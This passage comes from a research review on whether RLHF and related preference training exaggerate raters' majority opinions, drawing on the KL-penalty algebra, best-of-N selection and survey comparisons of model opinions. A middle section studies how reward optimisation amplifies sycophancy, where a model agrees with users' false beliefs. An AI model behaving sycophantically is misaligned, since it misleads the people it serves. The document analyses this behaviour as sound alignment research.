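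The KL penalty has two parts. One rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, and the other penalizes replies to which the reference model assigns low probability. A single number, β, weights both parts, so a developer who raises β to keep more variety also keeps the model closer to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose separate weights.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the collapse is already present in the distribution that a perfect training run would reach, so a better training algorithm would only get closer to it. In a summary of the work, they explain that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. When the regularization strength β is 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward gap of 0.01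 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 22,000.

They also point out that when two replies have equal rewards, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, at any β. If the raters split exactly evenly and the reference model gives A 80% of the time, the trained model will too. They focus largely on tasks with checkable answers, where several correct solutions earn the same reward, but the algebra is the same for an evenly split pool of raters.

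These diagnoses are compatible. They all imply that the trained model reproduces *p* when β = 1 and the reference model is even, and that a departure from either condition generally produces a mismatch. Xiao and colleagues also note that a smaller β worsens the bias, although most of their analysis sets β to 1.

Researchers disagree more about whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and the penalty opposes that pressure but needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

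That proof shows only that every answer keeps some probability if the reference model gave it any. The 80% majority in the table meets this condition, since the other answer still appears about once in a million replies, but the model has still collapsed under the definition of mode collapse used here.

In the two-answer case, the penalty does act as a brake. With an even reference model, a 51% majority becomes 100% without any penalty, 60% at β = 0.1 and 51% at β = 1, so removing the penalty would make the exaggeration worse. Slocum and colleagues are right that the usual penalty fails to preserve the pool's split, but it fails because its weight is too small. A larger weight would also preserve the reference model's leanings.

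Another proposal is to change how training measures distance from the reference model. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over replies from the model being trained, while forward KL averages over replies from the reference model. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because, when used to fit a simple distribution to one with several peaks, it tends to settle on a single peak. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which is about training with checkable answers, argues that the field has neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

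GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition does not carry over, because the reward also shapes the target, and that either version can produce a concentrated target. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a broad family of alternatives, none of which removes the reference model's influence. Only the standard version matches the pool when β = 1 and the reference model is even.

Working out the two-answer case with forward KL suggests that both sides are partly right. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference model, forward KL turns a 55% majority into 81% and an 80% majority into 97%, while the standard penalty turns them into 88% and 99.9999%. Forward KL still amplifies the majority, but it leaves a 20% minority with about 3% of the replies, compared with about one in a million under the standard penalty.

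### When does a bias in the ratings grow?

A real model can express each view in countless ways, and some wordings earn more reward than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this more general case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. They divide the possible replies to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the formula below is a translation.) Their result amounts to

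odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies)

The averages are over replies the reference model would write. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the first average is larger than the second. If all replies within each group had the same reward, the formula would reduce to the two-answer formula.

When optimization is weak (large β), the condition simplifies, and agreement grows if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace that gap back to the ratings, using the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply in each pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds over all pairings is above zero.

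Winning most comparisons isn't enough to meet this condition. Suppose 90% of correcting replies are clumsy, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to them 60% of the time. The other 10% are excellent, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to them only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09), because raters' strong preference for the excellent corrections outweighs their mild preference against the clumsy ones. Weak optimization would make this model less sycophantic, even though its raters usually chose agreement.

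Under strong optimization, the result depends even more on the best replies in each group. Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 0.2, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have 0.6. From an even start, agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 0.1, because the few excellent corrections receive most of the probability. Similarly, a minority view that a model can occasionally argue very well might displace a majority view that it always argues adequately.

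Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" to mean that a view becomes more common than it was in the reference model, whereas here it means that the view becomes more common than it is in the pool. In the earlier example, a reference model that favored closing the centre 5% of the time ended at 28%. This increase in the majority's view met their condition, but the trained model was still well below the pool's 55%.

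Researchers tested whether the measured reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the gap in scores on a different model's replies, so it wasn't just a property of the replies being selected. The test supports the predicted direction of change, but it doesn't show how far training goes beyond the raters' own preferences, since nobody surveyed the people whose ratings trained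 those public reward models.

A model's tendency to agree with the user can also be mistaken for a political opinion. The same model may support or oppose the road closure depending on the user's position. Only a neutrally worded question can distinguish this tendency from a view that the model gives to everyone.

### How far do the assumptions hold?

Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution of replies to each prompt and that training finds the best distribution exactly. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data and warn that the approximations in deployed systems could change the predicted effects. The percentages in the table are therefore the endpoints of an ideal procedure, not forecasts for a particular model.

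**Stopping early.** Developers often end training before it reaches the optimum. If a model starts evenly split, with β = 0.1, and training stops halfway to the optimum in log-odds, a 55% majority grows to 73% instead of 88%, but an 80% majority still grows to 99.9%. Early stopping thus protects minorities mainly on closely divided questions. Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has used early stopping, and they argue that it can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the optimum itself is biased.

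The abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes idealized training in which the log-odds between two outcomes change in proportion to their difference in reward. If training works this way, a short run has much the same effect as a larger β. A developer could in principle stop when training has added the pool's log-odds only once, but the model would keep the reference model's leaning and many of the faults that training was meant to correct.

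The formula treats β as fixed. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models instead chose a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. The power 1/β therefore depends on the run, and developers don't know it in advance. The target also covers entire replies to many prompts. Dropping one of two equally likely opinions adds little divergence, so a generous target might not prevent it.

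Even a fixed β determines the amount of amplification only if the rewards are still log-odds. If a developer divides all rewards by five before training at β = 0.1, training raises the pool's odds to the second power, and a 55% majority ends at 60% instead of 88%. The range of typical β values that Slocum and colleagues report therefore indicates the amount of amplification only in systems that don't rescale the rewards.

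The exaggeration also occurs in best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N replies and doesn't depend on training reaching an optimum. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and the reward model scores A higher by any margin. The selected reply is B only if all N candidates are B, so A wins 94% of the time with N = 4 and 99.998% of the time with N = 16. A 51% majority for A produces the same result as an 80% one, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

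Small differences multiply in long replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If each word has a probability of 0.6, a reply of 100 words is about 27,000 times as likely as one of 120 words, even if the two express the same view. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two small open models and found that the reference model often gave one of the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this.

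They present this as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice. It may show collapse among individual replies, but it is weak evidence about opinions. A model's share for closing the city centre is the total probability of all the replies that favor closure, whatever their length or wording. A given essay for closure can be 27,000 times as likely as a given essay against it even when the two positions are equally common overall. Measuring the balance of opinion requires grouping many replies by their position, as the formula from Shapira and colleagues does.

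The derivation treats each question separately, as if each had its own accurate reward gap. In practice, one reward model scores replies to all prompts, so training it on one comparison affects its scores on others. For comparisons that most raters called a tie, Zhang and colleagues' reward model still implied, on average, a 58% preference for one reply. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, that 58% would become 96%. Training could then produce near-unanimity on a question where the raters had no majority.

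Shapira and colleagues prove that their link between ratings and rewards holds despite some errors of this kind, but only if the bias in the ratings is large enough compared with the reward model's error. This guarantee is least useful for slim majorities. If all preference rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is wrong by two percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to apply. A 55% majority has log-odds of only 0.20, so the theorem doesn't establish which side the reward favors.

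The language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training mostly rewards decisive answers to questions with one good answer, the model may become more decisive on contested questions too. The two-answer formula can't predict the size of that effect, because it assumes that raters judged the contested question itself.

### When sharpening corrects mistakes

Exaggerating a majority can be useful when the minority is mistaken. Suppose raters compare a correct and an incorrect answer to a factual question, and each has a 30% chance of carelessly choosing the wrong one. A model that reproduced the ratings would be wrong 30% of the time. A model given standard training with β = 0.1, starting from a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, would be wrong about once in 5,000 replies. Slocum and colleagues make this argument, comparing the effect to a majority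 vote that cancels random errors. They found that their method worked best when it sharpened preferences less than standard training does, but more than it would to match the pool of raters exactly.

The argument depends on the errors being independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that random lapses tend to average out over many ratings, while shifts that push judgments in the same direction do not. They worry that prolonged stress at work might change what raters prefer, and they propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not show that it has happened. The distinction applies to any shared mistake. If a common misconception leads 60% of raters to choose the wrong answer, sharpening at β = 0.1 makes the model wrong 98% of the time.

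The evidence is mixed on how much of the disagreement in real ratings is error. Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the variation in Anthropic's data to noise, but errors in a reply were a factor in only a minority of the disputed comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined. When raters disagree because they want different lengths or formats, sharpening removes a legitimate preference.

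Sharpening can be harmful even when a question has a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A model that kept this split would need two or three attempts on average to try coordinates. A model trained at β = 0.1, from a reference model equally likely to use either method, would need about 59.

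## When the raters' split is known, does the trained model exceed it?

The algebra predicts a large effect when β is small. Because the raters' split is rarely known for commercial models, the closest tests use training signals that researchers made themselves. In the most direct test, models took the majority's side on more questions than the labels did. But that test didn't measure how strongly the models favored that side on any single question, so it doesn't establish amplification.

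### Labels split 75 to 25 and 55 to 45

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, so every setting has twelve runs.

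For RLHF, they first fitted reward models to between 219 and 254 comparisons each, one per training question. In one condition, every label favored the target side. In the other two, they reversed a random 25% or 45% of the labels. They then trained Llama 3.1 against each reward model at eight values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.001 in the convention used here. They tested the model on neutrally worded questions from outside the training set and counted how often it gave the target side the higher probability.

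| Labels for the target side | Reward model scores that side higher | Typical reward gap | Trained model favors that side, β = 0.2 | Trained model favors that side, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 0.34 | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 96% | 0.13 | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 66% | 0.01 or less | 47% | 70% |

Except for the labels and reward gaps, the figures are percentages of unseen questions, averaged over the runs. Under the strongest optimization, reversing a quarter of the labels made no visible difference. The model took the target side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% without the reversal. Reversing 45% of the labels lowered this to 70%, still above the 55% of labels that favored the target side.

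Most of that increase was already present in the reward models. Models fitted to 75/25 labels scored the target side higher on about 96% of unseen questions, and those fitted to 55/45 labels did so on about 66%. RLHF at the strongest setting roughly reproduced both figures.

When β is this small, the theory predicts near-unanimity from a slim majority if the reward model is accurate. The 55/45 result looks milder, but these reward models had only about 236 labels to learn from. In a set that size, a 55% majority is a lead of 24 labels. If each label were equally likely to favor either side, one side would lead by at least that much about one time in eight. The same majority would be easier to detect in a larger set of comparisons, so the 70% may understate the effect of a slim majority.

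### What does a reversed label stand for?

The experiment had one label per question and reversed the labels on random questions. This isn't the same as having raters who split on each question, and different kinds of rater pool could have produced the same set of labels.

Suppose a pool splits 75 to 25 on every question, and one randomly chosen rater labels each. About a quarter of the labels will favor the minority's side, scattered at random as they were in the experiment. A model that matched this pool would give the majority's side a 75% probability on every question. The researchers' count would still put the model on the majority's side for 100% of questions, because that side would always be more likely.

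Alternatively, the pool might be unanimous on every question but favor the target side on only three quarters of them. The labels would look the same, but a model that matched this pool would take the target side on 75% of the questions. The observed 93% falls between that 75% and the higher figure expected from a pool that divides on every question.

Real disagreement also usually varies with the question, and random reversals remove that pattern. People may be nearly unanimous about whether to question a doctor's advice but evenly split over travel plans, and a model could learn from enough ratings which kinds of question are contested. In the experiment, nothing about a question indicated whether its label had been reversed.

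Dierking and colleagues don't report the average probabilities needed to compare the model with a divided pool of raters, but their reward gaps allow an estimate. A 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.10. After training on 75/25 labels, the typical gap was 0.13, which implies a preference of only 53%. So these reward models nearly always ranked the majority's side first, but their gaps implied a much smaller majority than the labels contained, probably because each model had only six or seven updates.

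With a gap of 0.13 and an evenly split reference model, the formula gives the majority's side 66% at β = 0.2, 79% at β = 0.1 and 99.9998% at β = 0.01. At the upper end of the range of β that developers typically choose, the trained model would nearly match its labels. At the lower end, it would almost never take the minority's side. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they illustrate how far compressed rewards can offset a small β.

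Dierking and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, A and B, which weakens their measurements. Before training, Llama 3.1 put 91–95% of its probability on those two letters. After RLHF with unanimous labels, the average was at most 41%, and only 13% at β = 0.1, so the comparison was between two answers that the model might seldom give. The training objective covered only the two supplied answers and did not stop probability from moving to other text. A check using the full answer sentences gave similar counts. The researchers also ran each setting only once, and with unanimous labels the count fell from 96% to 86% when β went from 0.005 to 0.002, so small differences between conditions mean little.

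At β = 0.1, one of the weaker settings, both runs on attitudes to hierarchy ended up favoring equality, whichever side the reward model scored higher, because the reference model already leaned that way. The run trained toward hierarchy ended up favoring it only when β fell to 0.02.

### How far does one-sided training spread?

Most of the paper's experiments can't show amplification because they used unanimous labels, which a model matches by always taking the trained side. The experiments still show how widely a narrow signal can spread, which matters because few comparisons in ordinary preference data concern contested questions.

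After three passes of SFT, Llama 3.1 took the trained side on 100% of unseen questions about topics in the training data and on 99% of questions about work or family, two topics absent from that data. The same thing happened when the base model had favored the other side. GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemma 4 also moved to the trained side on nearly all unseen questions early in training. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had much the same effect at every β tested from 2 to 0.05, as the formula predicts for unanimous labels.

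The preference also appeared when the model answered in its own words, although it had been trained only to choose between two supplied answers. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 most strongly favored the trained side. SFT raised the average from 4.00 to 6.09. RLHF with unanimous labels produced averages from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001, although at the strongest settings the judge rejected about a third of the answers as malformed.

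These averages don't show how uniform the answers were. An average of 6.1 could mean that every answer leaned clearly toward the trained side, or that 85% took the strongest position for it and 15% the strongest position against it. A divided pool of raters might accept the second pattern as a fair reflection of its views, but not the first.

### Can the model still take the other side?

A one-sided default matters less if a user can override it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to answer according to one side's principle and then the other's, giving credit only when it followed both instructions. Before training, Llama 3.1 followed both on 88% of the questions. After SFT, it followed both on 0.9%, because it picked the trained side regardless of the instruction.

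The ability declined much less in free-form answers. When told to argue for the side it was trained against, the SFT model scored 5.12 toward that side, down from 6.28 before training but still above the balanced score of 4.

The researchers also asked the model which answer expressed a given principle, without asking it to adopt that principle. Success on this task fell from 76% to 11%, so the model usually wasn't identifying the opposing answer and then declining to give it. Further training on these identification questions alone raised success on them to 94% and restored the model's ability to follow both instructions to 95%. But the two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with the format.

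After this repair, the model still took the trained side on 90% of neutral questions. Restoring a model's ability to represent the minority view when asked therefore does little for users who don't ask for it.

### Real survey majorities as labels

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with real opinions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They kept 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities, each above 65%. They also kept 97 questions that divided atheists from Protestants in the same way. They then trained models on one group's majority answers and tested them on held-out questions.

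The untrained model already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the held-out political questions. After training, models gave their assigned group's answer on 93% of political questions, averaged over the two groups, and on 89% of religious ones. The two post-training figures measure how well a model predicted the majority view in a group, so they can't be compared with the share of people in the group who held that view.

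The labels had already removed the disagreement, since a question on which 66% of very liberal Democrats agreed received the same label as one on which 95% did. Because Pew had recorded the full split, a better test could use the same data to train one model on the majority answers and another on answers drawn in proportion to the group's split, then compare each model's probabilities with the group's percentages on the held-back questions.

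### When a smaller group wants something else

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of a minority among simulated raters. In a small experiment with GPT-2, a majority that supplied 80% of the comparisons preferred film reviews with positive sentiment, and a minority that supplied the rest preferred short ones. RLHF with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The minority lost out even though the two preferences were compatible, since a review can be both positive and short.

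In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
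| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

The smaller group's accuracy fell by 22 points when the split went from equal numbers to 2 to 1, but by only 7 more between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. Accuracy doesn't depend on the margin, so a modest majority can decide most disputed comparisons, leaving few for a larger majority to change. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found that reward models ranked the two sides almost the same way whether 75% or 100% of the labels favored the target.

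The researchers then trained Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, against these reward models. For three pairs of groups, GPT-4 judged whether each group would prefer the trained model to the original. When the ratio of the larger group to the smaller went from 1:1 to 10:1, the smaller group's win rate fell from 52–54% to 45–46%, while the larger group gained nothing, staying between 54% and 56%. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate of 45% isn't reliably different from 50%, but the decline appeared in all three pairs.

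Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must fall short of what a sufficiently distinctive group would want, by a minimum amount that grows as the group's share of the pool shrinks. This "impossibility result" concerns how well one model can satisfy groups with different wishes, and it would apply even to a model that reproduced its pool's split exactly. A minority's poor win rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model ignores the minority completely or that it gives the minority exactly its proportional share.

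Their alternative groups raters by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, then refits each reward model to its group. Training then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In the experiment, every simulated rater was in the correct group after four rounds. The resulting model had win rates of 55–58% for one group and 56–60% for the other.

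The smaller group's gain was 10 to 15 points over the 10-to-1 condition and 2 to 8 points over the 1-to-1 condition. The second comparison seems fairer, because the researchers seem to have used equally large groups for their own method. The method also doesn't aim to match the split in the pool, since it treats a group with a tenth of the raters as equal to a group with the rest.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) examines DPO on data with a known distribution of beliefs. It tracks the reward margin, which is β times the change from the reference model in the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one. During training, the margins for the most common beliefs rose, while those for the least common stayed negative and fell further. The paper presents this as DPO's failure to serve minority preferences, but a negative margin alone isn't evidence of amplification. If the reference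 model gives two replies equally often and the raters split 70 to 30, a model that matches the raters must also give the minority's reply less often than the reference model does, so its margin for the minority is negative.

### Ratings from Americans and Germans

Simulated groups have clear-cut preferences that real raters may lack. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five model replies to gender-related prompts and rated each reply for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. On average, three people rated each reply.

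The raters gave a reply different ratings in about 85% of cases, though on a five-point scale "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different. Male raters had 18% lower odds than female raters of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservative raters than for liberal ones, and 44% higher for Black raters than for white ones.

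The researchers used DPO to tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from one group at a time. Models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and white raters' ratings led to higher scores than Black raters'. The differences were 3 to 5 percentage points.

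This is good evidence that the pool's composition affects the model, and therefore that skew matters. The direction of the effect is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o mini scored the replies. If a group rates emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o mini, a model tuned successfully on that group's feedback could still score low. The reported agreement between GPT-4o mini and two human experts was 85%, based on 50 replies.

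Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. Using every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging each reply's ratings reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority votes, 0.146 with only the first rater's judgment, and 0.039 with only the replies on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information.

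The models trained on majority votes changed less, which seems to contradict the idea that majority votes sharpen the signal. But the training sets also differed in size. The 1,761 replies had 5,475 toxicity ratings in total, and requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 replies. Size doesn't explain everything, since averaging also yields one label per reply and worked much better than using the first rater. An average preserves some of the information about degree that a vote discards.

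None of this shows whether a model exceeded its raters' split. The researchers had each tuned model give its single most likely reply to every prompt, so there was no distribution of replies to compare with the distribution of ratings. Training is also supposed to reduce toxicity, so a model less toxic than the average rater would tolerate hasn't necessarily exaggerated anyone's opinion.

### An experiment that would settle it

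No one seems to have asked a pool of raters for their opinions on contested questions, trained a model on the same people's ratings, and then asked the model those questions. The search for such a study was limited, so one may exist.

Some of the data needed for this comparison is available, but in separate sources. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes 31,250 human judgments of open-ended replies, with 25 ratings per reply, enough to estimate how people divide on an individual item. But the raters judged the replies and did not give their opinions on the subjects discussed. Dierking and colleagues considered several collections of raters' preferences for their experiments but rejected them because the replies weren't labeled with the perspective they expressed.

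A study to settle this question could begin with 300 raters and 100 contested questions, each with two defensible answers. The raters would first state their own opinions, then compare pairs of replies that argued opposite positions but matched in length and quality. The researchers would keep every vote. Half of the raters would follow the ordinary instructions to choose the more helpful reply, and the other half would choose the reply they agreed with. The difference between the two groups would show how much of any one-sidedness arises when people turn opinions into ratings.

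Next, the researchers would vary the split while holding everything else constant. If 210 of the 300 raters favored one answer, they could draw 110 supporters and 90 opponents for a 55% pool, 140 and 60 for a 70% pool, or 180 and 20 for a 90% pool. They would train the same reference model on each pool at several values of β, repeating each run several times. They would also swap the majority and minority answers in further runs to measure how much of the result came from the reference model's initial bias toward one answer.

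The trained models would then answer the questions in their own words, a few hundred times each at a temperature of 1. People who didn't know which model wrote a reply would classify its position. With 400 replies, a measured share of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Training should omit some questions, to show whether any exaggeration spreads to questions that nobody rated.

The possible results are easy to tell apart. The table assumes that the reference model gives the answer 50% of the time, or 60% in the last row.

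| What training does | Model's share with a 55% pool | With a 70% pool | With a 90% pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the pool | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Triples the pool's log-odds | 65% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Adopts the majority's side regardless of its size | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Leaves the reference model's leaning in place | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A result close to the top row at the settings developers use would be strong evidence against amplification. If the model's share rose faster than the pool's, researchers could compare the rate of increase in log-odds with the predicted 1/β, after allowing for any compression of the rewards.

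A cheaper version, without real raters, could reuse the materials from Dierking and colleagues. Researchers could include every training question 20 times, with 15 labels for one side and five for the other, instead of giving it a single label. They would fit the reward model until its gaps approached 1.10, then report the trained model's average probability for each side along with the count. This would test directly whether optimization enlarges a 75% majority on each question.

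## Do released models voice opinions more uniformly than people do?

Researchers rarely know what a released model's raters thought, so they ask the model survey questions and compare its answers with the public's. The difference between them combines skew and amplification. Some results help separate the two, because a model that had only moved toward one group's views would match that group better than before.

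### Pew's questions and the modal answer

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023) built the full OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked in 15 polls of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Some were base models and others were tuned on human feedback. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to total 100%.

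Many of the questions have ordered options, such as a range from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than a complete reversal. The researchers therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting how many steps along the scale each part moves. With N options, the score for a question is

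1 − distance / (N − 1)

and a score of 1 is a perfect match. If everyone picks the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second scores 0.67 and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0.

The table compares davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF.

| Survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
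| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model was about equally close to liberals and conservatives. The tuned model was clearly closer to liberals than to conservatives, a skew relative to the public, but it matched liberals less well than the base model did. A simple shift toward liberal opinion would have improved that match.

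A made-up question with two options shows what could produce this pattern. Suppose liberals split 70 to 30 and conservatives split 30 to 70. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.80 with both groups. If it matched the liberals' split exactly, it would score 1.00 with them and 0.60 with conservatives. If it gave the liberals' majority answer 99% of the time, it would score 0.71 with liberals and 0.31 with conservatives. Both scores fall below 0.80 only in the last case, and the score with conservatives falls further, as it does in the table.

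On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas even people of the same party usually disagreed. Santurkar and colleagues then tested whether the model reproduced the most common opinions of a particular group. They took each group's answers on contentious topics, exaggerated them until the most common answer dominated, and checked whether the model was closer to the exaggerated version than to the real one. This was true of text-davinci-003, which most closely matched the most common views of liberals and moderates, but not of the other models.

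The researchers exaggerated the answers with temperature scaling, which raises each answer's share to a power and rescales the results. The formula for the optimum of preference optimization does the same to the raters' preferences when the reference model gives every answer equal probability. So text-davinci-003 looked roughly like the model the theory predicts after strong optimization on a pool of raters who resembled Pew's liberals and moderates.

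Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the model matched best line up with the InstructGPT contractors. But they warn against concluding that they had recovered the raters' views, because the data and crowdworkers behind OpenAI's production models aren't public. It is therefore unknown whether the model's raters resembled these groups. If nearly all the raters approved of Biden, the model's 99% would reflect their skew without amplifying it. The modal test is also a weak way to identify a group, since liberals and moderates often have the same most common answer.

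The comparison with davinci isn't a clean before and after, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model. The score also rewards indecision, as Elle's measure for reward models does. Of the nine models, ada, one of the smallest, was the best match for every ideological group, probably more because it spread its probability widely than because it captured American opinion well. The fall in the tuned model's scores is good evidence that it was more decisive than the public, but not that base models had represented the public well.

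### The same answer a thousand times

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave text-davinci-003 14 psychology studies that a large replication project had already run on people, with about 1,000 runs per study at a temperature of 1. In six studies, the answers to a central question varied so little that the planned analysis was impossible. Some of these questions were about political orientation, whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and whether to choose $50 or a kiss from a film star. The researchers call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered as if such questions had a right answer.

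A model from another company showed a similar concentration. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,556 questions from two international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA and posed them to an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

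This example comes closer than most to comparing a model with the people who gave the feedback. According to Durmus and colleagues, these people were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. If they held typical American views, about two in five of them would have chosen the economy. But the regular contributors whom Bai and colleagues surveyed for an earlier Anthropic assistant were much younger than the US population, and nobody asked them this question. Durmus and colleagues also picked the example to illustrate high confidence, which they report only for "some questions".

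They also varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This counts against the idea that RLHF had steadily moved the model toward views typical of its raters' nationality or politics. It is weaker evidence about uniformity, because a model's answers can become more concentrated while the ranking of the countries it most resembles stays the same.

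### What do survey-style tests measure?

Park and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 place itself on a political scale. It described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the order of the options. Its answers to questions about what matters in morality then leaned right whether it had called itself conservative or liberal, although the same model nearly always approved of Biden in the other test.

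The same prompt kept producing the same answer, but in this case the order of the options mostly determined that answer. With only the original order, the model would appear to give conservative answers almost every time. Averaging the two orders would give about 50% conservative answers and make its politics look balanced, but neither figure describes an opinion. Order can't explain everything, however. Park and colleagues found in a follow-up that most of the "correct answers" persisted when the order changed, and Santurkar and colleagues got the same overall results when they repeated their analysis with shuffled options.

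Small changes in wording can also reverse a model's answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed by only a word or two. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and those of a version of the open model Mistral did so on 14. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so repeating any one version of the question would have produced the same answer.

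Repeating one prompt is a poor way to measure how one-sided a model is. If a model always agrees under one wording and always disagrees under another, repeating either prompt gives unanimous answers, while sampling both wordings equally gives an even split. The even split is closer to what a population of users would see, since they don't all type the same sentence.

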